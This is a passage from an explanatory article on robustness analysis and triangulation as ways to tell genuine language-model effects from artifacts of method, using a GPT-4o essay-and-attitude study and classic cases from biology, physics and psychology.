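# Robustness analysis and triangulation as tests of whether a language model effect is genuine

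## What robustness analysis is and why language model research needs it

Robustness analysis is a method for deciding whether a scientific result reflects the thing under study or the way somebody studied it. The philosopher of science William Wimsatt described it in 1981, drawing on the practices of biologists, psychologists and physicists. Its central idea is that a result deserves more trust when several independent methods all produce it. Research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now needs the method because a good number of the odd or suggestive patterns reported in their writing have each been shown with only one model and one set of instructions.

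### An effect in one model

One such report comes from *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), which collected 150 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o during one week of October 2024. GPT-4o wrote an essay favorable to Russian president Vladimir Putin in 50 conversations, an unfavorable one in another 50, and an essay about the normal distribution in the 50 control conversations. The experimenters then announced an unrelated task, asked for the model's "true perceptions" of Putin, and had it answer four questions about him on seven-point scales. The ratings still followed the essays. Measured in standard deviations, Putin's average score was 1.04 after the favorable essays, about zero after the control essays and −1.03 after the unfavorable ones.

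People's views drift in a similar way when they argue for a position they reject, mainly if they believe they chose to do so freely. Theories of cognitive dissonance attribute this drift to a conflict between what people think and what they have just chosen to do. So Lehr and colleagues ran a second study of 900 conversations, in which they gave GPT-4o a nominal choice of which essay to write in some conversations and assigned the essay in others. Offering a choice enlarged the shift, from 0.85 to 1.24 for favorable essays and from −0.91 to −1.08 for unfavorable ones. They concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analog of humanlike selfhood, but left open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

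This is a recorded effect, a pattern in model behavior that someone has observed and described but not yet explained. It may be an artifact, a pattern that comes from the measurement method rather than from the feature the method was supposed to measure.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the developer adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it predicts the next token well across a very large amount of text. Post-training adjusts the weights further, typically using sample answers and ratings of the model's own answers, so that the model follows instructions and responds in a certain style. Models from one developer or lineage that share weights, training data or a training recipe form a model family. The prompt is the text the model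 receives, including any earlier conversation. Sampling picks each next token at random according to the computed probabilities, so one prompt can yield many different answers. Activations are the internal numbers the network computes between reading the prompt and producing the next token, and researchers with access to them can record or alter them.

GPT-4o's ratings vary from run to run because its outputs are sampled, so two batches of runs can differ by luck. Luck is a poor explanation of the main shift, since the favorable and control groups lie 2.16 standard deviations apart with 50 runs in each. It is a more plausible explanation of the smallest result, the effect of choice on the unfavorable essays, where the gap is a quarter of a standard deviation and the p-value is 0.03. In pilot runs, Lehr and colleagues also noticed that ratings varied from day to day and between ChatGPT accounts.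 If they had collected all the unfavorable essays on an account that happened to be rating Putin low, the difference between accounts would have looked like an effect of the essay. They therefore ran the prompts in threes, one of each kind, with each set of three on the same account and day.

The wording of the prompts may also produce an apparent effect. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, reports that extra spaces, altered punctuation or reordered examples can change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg found that biases in how answer options were presented had confounded earlier work on models' moral preferences. The Putin script told GPT-4o which essay the requesters needed, and a model whose post-training rewarded agreeable answers might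 rate Putin to match the opinion this request seemed to imply. The experimenters announced the "unrelated task" to reduce this risk. The outright orders in the second study do not remove the cue, because they also named the wanted essay.

The scoring method can also change the result. GPT-4o answered each question with a number and a verbal description, and the two occasionally disagreed. For example, it gave the number 3.5 with a description that corresponds to 2.5 on the scale. The main analysis combines both. In a simple comparison, the effect of choice on the unfavorable essays is significant at the usual 0.05 level with the verbal scores (p = 0.015) but not with the numeric ones (p = 0.069). In a fuller statistical model, choice matters under either scoring. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) reports that results on multiple-choice tasks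 also depend on the scoring method.

Finally, the effect may come from GPT-4o's particular training. Its pretraining text probably includes accounts of dissonance experiments, and its post-training may have favored answers that agree with what the model has just written. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in language model agents, supports the first possibility for models in general, since it found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. GPT-4o's training is part of the subject if the claim is about GPT-4o, but if the claim is about language models as a class, the choice of model is part of the method, and that model's peculiarities can mislead. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) describes this variation across models and versions, together with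 the randomness of the output, as the central methodological problem of research with these systems.

Data are the records a particular experiment produces, in this case about a thousand conversations and their ratings. A phenomenon is a stable feature of a model or class of models that researchers infer from such data and that a theory could explain.

### Wimsatt's four procedures

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, offered a way to make that inference with some safety. He defined robustness analysis through four procedures and applied the word "robust" to whatever stays invariant under them. (Machine learning engineers often use the word for a system's resistance to corrupted or hostile input, which is a separate matter.)

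Robustness analysis begins with several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring the thing in question. For the essay effect, an experimenter could keep the essay and replace the seven-point questions with a forced choice between two descriptions of Putin. The experimenter could also ask the model to draft an encyclopedia entry about him, then have it scored by a reader who doesn't know about the essay. Another laboratory could write new prompts or test a different company's model. Someone with access to a model's activations could look for a representation of approval and check whether the essay changes it.

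Wimsatt asks researchers to analyze these processes as well as collect them, because their agreement has value only if they are at least partly independent. For example, GPT-4o's answers to the original four questions are consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of consistency among questions, is 0.84), but every question followed the same essay and the same script, so a fault in the script would affect all four. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports somewhat wider checks on a different effect, the preference of models for themselves in a word-pairing task. The experimenters reworded the instructions, and in one variation they replaced generically good and bad words with adjectives about a model's performance. But they kept the pairing task, so any error it introduces would remain.

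The next step is to find what the results have in common. This takes judgment, because results seldom agree in every detail and someone has to state which part stayed the same. In both GPT-4o studies, ratings moved toward the slant of the essay, with and without the offer of a choice, but the gap between favorable and unfavorable conditions was 3.2 standard deviations without the choice and 4.2 with it. The better-supported candidate for a robust result is therefore the modest claim that GPT-4o's ratings move toward the essay's slant. The claim that they move further under choice has less support, because it rests on a single study that offered the choice in only one way.

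The third procedure is to determine the range of processes over which the result holds and the conditions it depends on. A condition outside which the effect disappears is a scope condition. For the essay effect, the revealing condition to vary is who wrote the essay. Cummins and colleagues, in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, showed that an essay's slant moves GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it. If so, the effect is broader than the first report implied. This counts against the first explanation, dissonance, which requires a conflict with one's own conduct that someone else's essay doesn't create.

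Lehr and colleagues had anticipated a rival explanation of this kind, which they called a context window effect, in which positive text earlier in a conversation makes positive text later on more probable. They granted that it might produce part of the shift and relied instead on the influence of choice, which it does not predict. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, then answered that new data invalidate the critics' evidence. The authorship question is still in dispute, but the exchange has at least identified the condition that matters. Other conditions need testing too, because in the experiments of *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, one sentence assigning the model a persona could erase, weaken or reverse an effect, depending on the effect.

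Finally, the investigator analyzes and explains the relevant failures of invariance. Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, discusses a case from cell biology that shows why this step matters. Microscopists once took the mesosome for a new organelle in bacteria, and it appeared under a variety of preparation methods. But its size and number varied with the method in ways that made no sense for a real cellular body. By the mid-1980s, biologists knew how to produce or avoid mesosomes, and they had very strong evidence that mesosomes were infoldings of the cell membrane caused by the preparation itself. Counting the methods that did and did not find mesosomes would not have settled the question.

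The Putin study includes a small example of the same work. The effect of choice looked weak for the unfavorable essays. Lehr and colleagues explained that offering a choice raised ratings slightly in general (from −0.10 to about zero in the control group), which enlarged the effect for favorable essays and hid part of it for unfavorable ones. A larger failure would also need an explanation. If the shift vanished in another company's model, that model might carry less over from earlier text, or its post-training might have taught it a stock neutral answer about politicians, which would hide the shift without removing it.

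*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about mental capacities in language models, uses the term "Robustness Strategy" for doubting that a model has some capacity because its performance collapses when the task changes slightly. The paper compares the model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's, and who may therefore have cheated. This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on ruling out other explanations of the collapse, a step that arguments from failure often skip.

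### Levins and Campbell

Wimsatt took the word "robust" from the population biologist Richard Levins. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) argued that a faithful mathematical model of an ecosystem would have too many quantities to measure and equations that nobody could solve. Biologists must therefore simplify, but then they cannot tell whether a result reflects nature or the simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that biologists should treat one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and trust what they all imply.

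Levins's example of a robust theorem is that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, so that they do fairly well under a wide range of conditions. He derived this from one model with two distinct habitats and another with a continuous range of habitats. Both models calculate the best possible population and ignore genetics, so he added a third model with explicit genes to test whether the result depended on that shared simplification.

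He set beside it a theorem that fails the test, the claim that a high intrinsic rate of increase makes for a smaller average population. It follows from the standard equation of population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the size of the population, r its intrinsic rate of increase and K the number that the environment can support. In this equation a high r speeds the climb toward K from below, but it also speeds the crash when the population stands above K, and biologists never meant r to do the second job. Add a term −px for losses to predators and the conclusion can turn round. The population now settles where r(K − x)/K equals p, that is, at x = K(1 − p/r), and a higher r gives a larger population. The theorem had depended on a detail of the equation.

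Scholars have since disagreed about how much such agreement proves. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, a commentary on Levins, denies that he meant his method to guarantee truth. It compares the method to the old advice that left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers should look for the points where independent lies meet. The main critique is Orzack and Sober's *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). *Strategies of model building in population genetics* replies to them that robustness analysis provides "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

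The other root of robustness analysis is in psychology. Wimsatt wrote his chapter for a volume in honor of Donald Campbell, who had argued for triangulation, his term for using different methods to detect the same phenomenon so that the errors of any one method cannot explain the result. Campbell's opponents held that a theoretical term means no more than the operation that measures it, so two operations measure two different things and their agreement has no particular significance. Campbell replied, as Wimsatt reports, that every instrument also responds to things it was not meant to measure. A galvanometer's reading, for example, depends on the current but also on the needle's inertia and friction. Since psychologists have no perfect measure to check the others against, they do best to use two or more imperfect measures that are affected by different irrelevant factors. Campbell and Donald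 Fiske developed this idea into a formal matrix for psychological tests.

Campbell's approach fits language model research better than Levins's, because Levins varied the assumptions of equations while Campbell varied measuring instruments, and a prompt with a rating scale is a measuring instrument. GPT-4o's rating of Putin may reflect something like an evaluation of him, but it may equally reflect how the model tends to use seven-point scales. A second rating scale would have the same problem. Having the model draft an encyclopedia entry would also introduce errors, but mostly different ones.

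### A fallible heuristic

Wimsatt classed robustness analysis as a heuristic. By this he meant that it does not guarantee a correct answer, that it takes much less effort than a procedure that would, and that its errors are systematic. The last property is useful because anyone who understands how a heuristic works can predict where it will go wrong.

Robustness analysis can mislead when the methods only seem independent. Wimsatt calls the result pseudo-robustness, and his main example is a set of mathematical models in evolutionary biology whose results on group selection agreed because the models shared mistaken assumptions. This can easily happen in language model research. A researcher could rewrite the Putin script a hundred times, run every version on five models with overlapping pretraining text and have a sixth model grade the answers. The results might agree overwhelmingly and still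 have a single cause, such as the cue about which essay the requesters wanted.

The opposite error, dismissing a real effect as noise, gets less attention. Wimsatt retells Campbell's story of satellite pictures of Mars, which scientists sharpened by combining many images so that random noise would average out. The procedure also removed Deimos, one of the planet's moons, because it moved between exposures and so looked like noise. The scientists recovered it only because they knew it was there and adjusted the program to find it. Averaging over many prompts could similarly hide an effect that a model shows under only one persona, and researchers would have no independent reason to look for it.

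### What "genuine" means

Calling an effect genuine, then, means claiming that it is not an artifact of one means of detection. The claim is deliberately narrow. Wimsatt wanted a "local" criterion, the kind working scientists use to tell real results from artifacts, and he held that no criterion gives certainty.

A genuine effect can be unimportant or temporary. A model's preference for the first option in a list might appear under every method researchers try and still not matter to anyone outside the field. A developer can also train an effect away in the next version, but the earlier version will still have had it.

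A genuine effect need not be humanlike either, though this is the easiest meaning to read into the word "genuine" because so many recorded effects have names from human psychology. *Representation Without Control* (2026), which tests language models for a known quirk in human decisions about money, warns that a model may reproduce a human pattern of behavior through a mechanism that doesn't resemble the human one. Lehr and colleagues likewise caution that something that walks and talks like a duck may still not be a duck. The shift in GPT-4o's ratings toward the essay could pass every test Wimsatt proposed and still turn out to be entirely a context window effect, in which case it would be genuine but misnamed.

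## Repeatability, stability and detection by several means

Someone who calls the shift in GPT-4o's ratings of Putin "robust" might mean that the same script will produce it again next month (repeatability), that it persists when the situation changes, for example when the essay is about another politician (stability), or that a different measure, such as the tone of an encyclopedia entry, also detects it (detection by several means). Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

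Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warned that researchers who confuse different kinds of robustness end up using the reasons for trusting one kind to defend another. Two of the kinds he surveyed concern reasoning, and *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* explains his terms for them. A conclusion has inferential robustness if different ways of drawing it from the same data agree, and derivational robustness if it follows from several theoretical models. Lehr and colleagues tested inferential robustness when they analyzed their ratings with both a simple comparison and a fuller statistical model. Woodward also discussed agreement between measurements, which corresponds to detection by several means, and robustness as a sign that a relationship is causal and not merely a correlation, which is closer to stability. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing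 the Robustness of Science*, suggest keeping "robust" for Wimsatt's sense and using "solid" for the looser everyday one.

### What repetition can remove

Repeating a procedure reduces the effect of chance. Suppose that each of GPT-4o's ratings is the sum of a real shift, a fixed bias b that comes from the script, and a random error. The average of n ratings is then the real shift plus b plus an average error whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n. With 50 runs this error is about a seventh of its size in a single run, and with 5,000 runs it is about a seventieth, but b is unchanged.

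The philosopher Robert Hudson objected that if triangulation depends on results being independent of each other, a scientist should be able to triangulate by using a single method many times, which seems absurd. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, reply that repetition is the best policy when a method has no bias. Someone estimating the average height of a population, for example, should take more random samples and has no reason to look for a second way of sampling. But scientists usually can't be sure that a method is unbiased, and each use of a biased method repeats the bias.

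Results from language models are especially easy to repeat. A researcher can often set a model to choose the most probable token every time, and the same prompt will then usually return the same answer. Further identical answers add almost no evidence that the effect is genuine. A failure to repeat can also be misleading, because the developer may have changed the model behind a product since the first test, so that the researcher is now testing a different model.

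### Stability is a separate question

Kuorikoski and Marchionni distinguish triangulation from showing that a phenomenon is causally robust. Triangulation helps establish that the phenomenon exists, while causal robustness means that it persists through disturbances and changes in background conditions.

Stability and detection by several means can occur separately. Two thermometers of different design can agree on a fever that is gone by evening. A single thermometer that reads two degrees too high will show a fever in every healthy patient, in every season and ward, but this consistency is not evidence of illness.

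A negative result therefore means different things in the two kinds of test. If GPT-4o's ratings follow essays about Putin but not essays about a film star, researchers have probably found a scope condition, and the effect may still be real for politicians. If the ratings follow the essay but no other measure of GPT-4o's opinion does, researchers have reason to doubt the rating scale itself.

With language models it is hard to change the method without changing the conditions, because the measuring question is part of the text the model responds to. A forced choice between two descriptions of Putin, for example, introduces words that the seven-point scale didn't contain. Unlike psychologists who study people, experimenters can limit this problem by copying a conversation where the essay ends and continuing one copy with the rating scale, another with the forced choice and a third with the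 encyclopedia entry. Everything before the measurement is then identical, and no measurement can influence another.

### Changing the object or the instrument

Kuorikoski and Marchionni discuss an example from physics that shows why it matters what an experimenter varies. Small particles suspended in a liquid jiggle constantly. Physicists explain this effect, called Brownian motion, by the impact of the liquid's molecules. An investigator who sees the motion with one type of pollen can try other types. If they all move, the cause isn't a peculiarity of the first pollen. But it could still be a vital force present in all pollen, or something about the liquid used every time, because only the pollen has changed. The physicist Jean Perrin varied the method too. He determined Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, through many different types of observation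 and experiment. These methods had much less in common, so a single mistake was less likely to affect them all.

The pollen example comes from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, who holds that robustness analysis works by eliminating rival explanations. Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept this strategy as legitimate but distinguish it from triangulation, which uses methods chosen to differ in as many relevant ways as possible, partly to guard against errors nobody has thought of. The advantage of changing one thing at a time is that if a result disappears, the experimenter knows where to look.

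Testing a second model family changes the model but not the method. If another company's model also rates Putin in line with the essay, the effect isn't peculiar to GPT-4o, but both results depend on the same script and scale. A questionnaire and an observed task are two instruments applied to one model. A paraphrase changes one instrument only slightly, since it normally leaves the task, answer format and scoring the same.

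| Kind of variation | What it varies | Doubt it removes if the effect survives | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model families | The object | The effect is a peculiarity of one developer's model | The shared prompt or scoring produces it, or the models learned it from similar text |
| Wordings | A small part of one instrument | The effect depends on one phrase or on punctuation | Something that every paraphrase keeps produces it, such as the answer scale |
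| Languages | The wording of the instrument, and also which of the model's training text is most relevant | The effect depends on the vocabulary or idiom of one language | The translated task has the same faulty design |
| Elicitation methods | The instrument | The effect comes from one answer format, such as a rating scale | An earlier part of the conversation gives the same cue to every method |
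| Behavioral against internal measures | The instrument, which now reads or alters activations as well as recording answers | The effect arises only in how the model words or selects its answer | Both measures respond to the same flaw in the prompt, or the researcher has misread the activations |

Two methods can be independent for one claim but not for another. Kuorikoski and Marchionni illustrate this with two ways of recording brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks the currents produced when neurons communicate. fMRI and MEG provide fairly independent evidence that a brain area is active. They are much less independent as evidence that someone is performing a particular mental function, because both depend on the same hypotheses about which area does what. Similarly, a rating scale and a forced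 choice are reasonably independent ways to find out whether GPT-4o's stated opinion of Putin has moved. They are poor independent evidence that GPT-4o has an attitude that would guide its other behavior, because both rely on the assumption that stated opinions reveal such an attitude.

The last row of the table looks the most promising because activations and answers seem to be very different kinds of data, but the same flaw in an experiment can affect both. A similar problem arises in economics, in a debate about whether people really care about fairness. People in laboratory games often give up money to punish an unfair partner, and critics suspect that the artificial setting causes this. Some researchers have scanned players' brains to find out. Kuorikoski and Marchionni point out that if something other than the unfairness provokes the players' emotion, a scan made during the same game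 will record that emotion too. They suggest changing the game, or altering the emotional response directly with a drug. Similarly, recording a model's activations while it reads the original Putin script would do little to rule out the cue about which essay the experimenters wanted as the explanation.

### Two hard cases

An artifact can be perfectly repeatable. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it would prefer to write poetry or code, always mentioning poetry first, and the model always picks the first option. It chooses poetry in 1,000 runs out of 1,000, and does so again a month later and under a dozen personas. Models from four other companies with the same bias also choose poetry. The result is repeatable, stable and consistent across model families, but it is an artifact of the order of the options and doesn't show that these models like poetry.

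Swapping the two options once would expose the error, whereas a hundred paraphrases that kept the order would not. Whether any variation changes the source of the error therefore matters more than the number of variations. The model's tendency to pick the first option is itself a phenomenon, and the swap would provide good evidence for it to a researcher who set out to study it.

Conversely, a real effect can appear only rarely. Eronen's *Robustness and Reality* gives an example from the neuroscience of vision. In the late 1960s, Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded from retinal ganglion cells in cats, which send visual information to the brain. Among hundreds of these cells, they found three that responded slowly and whose activity rose steadily with brightness. They called them luminance units but warned that treating them as a distinct category was risky. Nobody had seen them in another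 kind of experiment, and no theory predicted them.

Much later, a separate line of research found ganglion cells that contain their own light-sensitive pigment, melanopsin, and respond to light even when signals from the rods and cones are blocked. They make up only about 1 to 3 percent of ganglion cells and share the slow, steadily increasing response of the luminance units, so they are very probably the same cells. Although the cells are rare, the evidence for them is strong, because biologists can now find them by staining for melanopsin, by several kinds of electrical recording and by disabling genes.

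An effect that is rare among cells is not quite the same as one that depends on narrow conditions, but both are tempting to dismiss because most attempts fail to find them. If a language model shows an effect under only one persona, testing fifty more personas will mainly confirm that the effect is narrow. Researchers should keep the persona and change the instrument to find out whether the effect is real.

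### Eronen's argument about reality

Eronen generalizes from cases like the luminance units that people are justified in believing something is real to the extent that they can detect, measure, derive or produce it, or use it to explain other things, in a variety of independent ways. He argues that the more independent ways there are, the less likely they are to all be mistaken. The degree of justification depends on what a scientific community can do at a given time. For example, scientists in the 1960s had much less reason to believe in these cells, even though cats had them then too.

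No single item on Eronen's list is required. Astronomers can't produce a supernova, and they had good reason to believe in supernovae before anyone could explain them. This is encouraging for the study of language models, because researchers can establish that an effect exists before they have a theory of it, and many recorded effects have no accepted explanation. Eronen also doesn't treat detection by several means as the only route to justified belief, since one method may be reliable enough on its own.

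Hudson thinks this last situation is the one that matters. He argues that if one method is reliable, the others are unnecessary, and if none is reliable, adding more achieves nothing. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that this ignores cases where several methods are each somewhat reliable and at least roughly independent, so that their agreement can add support. Most studies of language models are cases of this kind, because nobody has a way to measure a model's preferences or opinions that is trustworthy enough to use alone.

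Hudson is still right to emphasize testing each method. According to Kuorikoski and Marchionni, brain researchers finally came to trust fMRI because an experiment stimulated a macaque's brain directly and showed that the images responded. A comparable test would be to train a known preference into a language model and check whether a questionnaire detects it.

A harder problem for Eronen's principle is making sure that different methods have detected the same thing. He drops Wimsatt's suggestion that being definable in several ways makes a thing more robust, because different definitions of a gene, for example, pick out different things. The same problem arises with words like "selfhood" and "preference". A rating shift, a favorable word pairing and a refusal to be replaced could all be labeled "selfhood" without being evidence of one underlying feature.

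### Agreement between theoretical models

Levins's robust theorems were results shared by simplified mathematical models, and their standing as evidence is much weaker. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, gives a clear example, which begins with the standard equations for predators and prey:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here V is the number of prey, P the number of predators, r the growth rate of the prey and m the death rate of the predators. The rate at which predators capture prey is a, and the rate at which they turn captured prey into new predators is b. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, P = r/a and V = m/(ab), so the ratio of predators to prey is rb/m. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the number of prey rises relative to the number of predators.

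This result, the Volterra principle, still holds when the equations are changed. If the environment can support only K prey, the ratio becomes r(abK − m)/(aKm), which also falls when pesticide is applied. The result also holds if each predator can eat only a limited amount. The original equations predict that the populations will rise and fall forever, but that prediction no longer follows once K is included. Weisberg concludes that the Volterra principle depends on a structure the models share, in which the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey.

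Orzack and Sober base their objection on the fact that this derivation uses no counts of real animals. According to Weisberg, they argued that a result shared by several models must be true if at least one of the models is true. But if all the models are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for the result. Robustness analysis would then be a nonempirical form of confirmation, a way of learning about the world by comparing equations.

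Levins replied that observation enters when biologists choose the shared core of their models and again when they test its predictions. Weisberg argues that agreement among models identifies a robust theorem but does not confirm it. The theorem is supported by earlier evidence that the kind of equations the models use can represent real populations. Applying it to a particular lake or forest requires evidence that the shared structure is present there and that nothing interferes with it. In *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) report broad agreement that the strong form of Levins's claim fails or holds only under very strict conditions.

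Eronen points out that the objection doesn't apply to the kind of robustness that mainly interested Wimsatt, because detecting something by several means normally involves observation. Experiments on language models involve observation too, although the word "model" may suggest otherwise. GPT-4o is an existing system, and experimenters observe its rating of Putin when they run it. They can't derive the rating from their own assumptions, and it could have come out the other way. Their methods may still share a bias, but the results would still be evidence, though flawed.

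The objection applies again when researchers use language models as stand-ins for people, for example to predict how voters would answer a survey. In that case GPT-4o is a model in Levins's sense, a simplified substitute for something else. If five language models agree about how voters would respond, researchers still haven't observed any voters. The agreement is evidence about voters only if there is separate evidence that language models represent voters accurately.

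## Why agreement between independent methods is evidence

Agreement between two methods supports a hypothesis because the methods would be unlikely to agree if the hypothesis were false. Such false agreement is more likely when a single error could affect both methods.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose we test whether an essay changed GPT-4o's stated opinion of Putin, using the forced choice and the encyclopedia entry described earlier. Assume, for illustration, that each method gives a positive result 80 percent of the time when the opinion has changed (its hit rate) and 20 percent of the time when it hasn't (its false-positive rate).

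The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a positive result from either method, this is 0.8/0.2 = 4. By Bayes's theorem, the odds on a hypothesis after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A researcher who began with even odds should therefore move to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent, after one positive result.

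Two methods err independently given the truth if, for someone who already knows whether the opinion changed, learning that one method got it right or wrong gives no further information about the other. In that case the probabilities of two positive results multiply:

If the opinion changed: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

If it did not change: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The joint likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.04 = 16, the product of the two individual ratios (4 × 4). More generally, Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, prove that two results that each support a hypothesis support it more strongly together than either does alone, if the results are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

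The qualification "given the truth" is essential. Newspaper and radio reports of a baseball game nearly always agree because both depend on the same game, and that shared dependence doesn't weaken them as evidence. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if the radio announcer were reading from the newspaper.

Suppose there is a one-half chance that both GPT-4o results come from the same source, so the second repeats the first. For example, both might be responses to the cue about which essay the requesters wanted. With a shared source, both results are positive with probability 0.8 if the opinion changed and 0.2 if it didn't. Averaging this with the independent case gives 0.72 and 0.12, so the joint ratio falls to 0.72/0.12 = 6. If the methods always share a source, the ratio is 4 and the second result adds nothing.

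| Chance of a single source | Both positive if the hypothesis is true | Both positive if it is false | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability of the hypothesis, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 94% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.656 | 0.056 | 11.7 | 92% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 | 86% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% | 31% |

Most of the loss comes from the rise in false agreement, shown in the third column. Between the first row and the row for a one-half chance, the probability of false agreement triples, while the probability of true agreement rises by only an eighth. Independent methods seldom make the same mistake, but a common source makes shared mistakes more likely.

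Adding more methods doesn't solve the problem if they might all repeat a single source. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that they do. Four positive results are then about 21 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't, compared with 256 times if the methods were certainly independent. For ten positive results, the ratio is only about 9, compared with more than a million. Ten successes are weaker evidence than four because independent methods that each miss one real effect in five should miss about two times in ten, so ten positive results make it more likely that the methods repeat a single source.

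Wimsatt approached the same question through the engineering theory of reliability. If an argument has m steps and each independently fails with probability p, the argument succeeds with probability (1 − p)^m. An argument with 100 steps that each fail 1 percent of the time succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. But if m independent routes lead to the same conclusion and any one of them is enough, the probability that they all fail is p^m. Two routes that each fail 20 percent of the time both fail only 4 percent of the time. This is why he preferred theories with many short, overlapping lines of support to theories that derive everything from a few axioms.

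When both routes support a conclusion, the probability that it is false also depends on how plausible it was to begin with, so it can be much higher than that 4 percent. In the first row of the table, a hypothesis that started with a 10 percent chance of being true still has a 36 percent chance of being false after two positive results. Many reported effects in language models are surprising, so even good agreement between two methods may leave considerable doubt.

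### Independence between causal processes

The calculation doesn't show what makes errors independent in a real experiment. Kuorikoski and Marchionni argue that independence depends on the causal processes that produce the data. A real effect is a common cause of both sets of results, and each method adds its own errors. When the methods work through different processes, they have reliability independence: a chance disturbance in one doesn't reach the other, and a systematic bias in one doesn't make the same bias in the other more likely.

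Two methods can be independent for one claim but not for another, as a comparison of fMRI and MEG showed. The forced choice and the encyclopedia entry together might be good evidence that GPT-4o's stated opinion changed but poor evidence that cognitive dissonance changed it, because favorable text carried over from the essay could produce both results as easily as dissonance could.

The methods don't have to differ in every respect. Kuorikoski and Marchionni point out that any two experiments depend on oxygen, since the scientists have to breathe, but nobody worries that oxygen explains the agreement. Stegenga and Menon similarly regard a shared assumption as harmless if it is extremely well established, such as the wave theory of light that two kinds of microscope both rely on. Two tests of GPT-4o can safely share the software that delivers its answers, but not a script that may prompt the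 answer.

One shared step can undermine a varied set of tests, as an experiment in genetics shows. In 1944, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that DNA was the substance that could turn harmless pneumococcus bacteria into a virulent type. Their evidence included the substance's chemical composition, molecular weight, absorption of ultraviolet light and movement in an electric field. Enzymes that break down DNA also inactivated the substance, while enzymes that break down protein did not. But all six pieces of evidence came from material isolated and purified in the same way. Critics replied that this material could contain up to 5 percent protein without the chemical tests detecting it, and that the protein might be what transformed the bacteria.

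Stegenga and Menon classify this as pseudo-robustness, even though the hypothesis was correct. If methods turn out to share a weakness, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seemed, but the conclusion may still be true.

Stegenga and Menon also argue that methods can share no materials or theories and still fail to support a hypothesis when their results are combined. In their example, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. The detective finds that the murderer has blond hair and type A blood. Among suspects from La Jolla, 60 percent are blond and 60 percent have type A blood, while both figures are 40 percent among the others. Each clue on its own therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 percent. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 percent of the others, so the two clues together lower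 the probability to 33 percent.

The hair analysis and the blood test are both sound, and neither depends on the other, but the features they measure are related among the suspects. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't claim that such cases are common. The case still shows that a researcher can't justify multiplying likelihood ratios merely by listing the differences between two instruments.

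### Twelve models of group selection

Wimsatt's main case of pseudo-robustness concerns group selection. This is the idea that a trait can spread because groups that have it survive longer or found more new groups, even if it disadvantages individuals within their group. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of group selection. They differed in many details but broadly led to the same conclusion, that group selection would rarely be a significant force in evolution. By Levins's standard, this conclusion looked like a robust theorem.

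Wade had also tested group selection directly, using flour beetles kept in many small, separate populations. In one treatment he founded each new generation of populations from the largest ones, and in another from the smallest. Populations in the two treatments soon differed greatly in size, so selection among groups could have a strong effect, at least in a laboratory.

Wade traced the conflict to five simplifying assumptions that the models shared, which were unrealistic and made group selection look weaker than it could be. One was that migrants from all groups mix in a single pool, from which the founders of new groups come at random. Suppose that 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of another equally large group carry a trait. If both send the same number of migrants, half the pool will carry the trait, and every new group will start with about that proportion. Group selection needs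 differences between groups, and the mixing has removed most of them. Wade's beetle populations each took their founders from a single parent population, so the differences survived.

The twelve models differed in many assumptions but shared the five that mattered, so they provided much less evidence than twelve independent results would have. Wade's experiments show that the models' agreement was no reason to rule out group selection. The experiments don't establish that group selection is common in nature, where conditions may be closer to those in the models.

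Wade discovered the shared assumptions because a different kind of evidence conflicted with the models. A thirteenth model that also assumed a migrant pool would have made the false consensus look stronger. Research on language models faces the same risk when a laboratory adapts each new test from the last one, or tests several models that were trained on similar text.

### Ruling out live rivals

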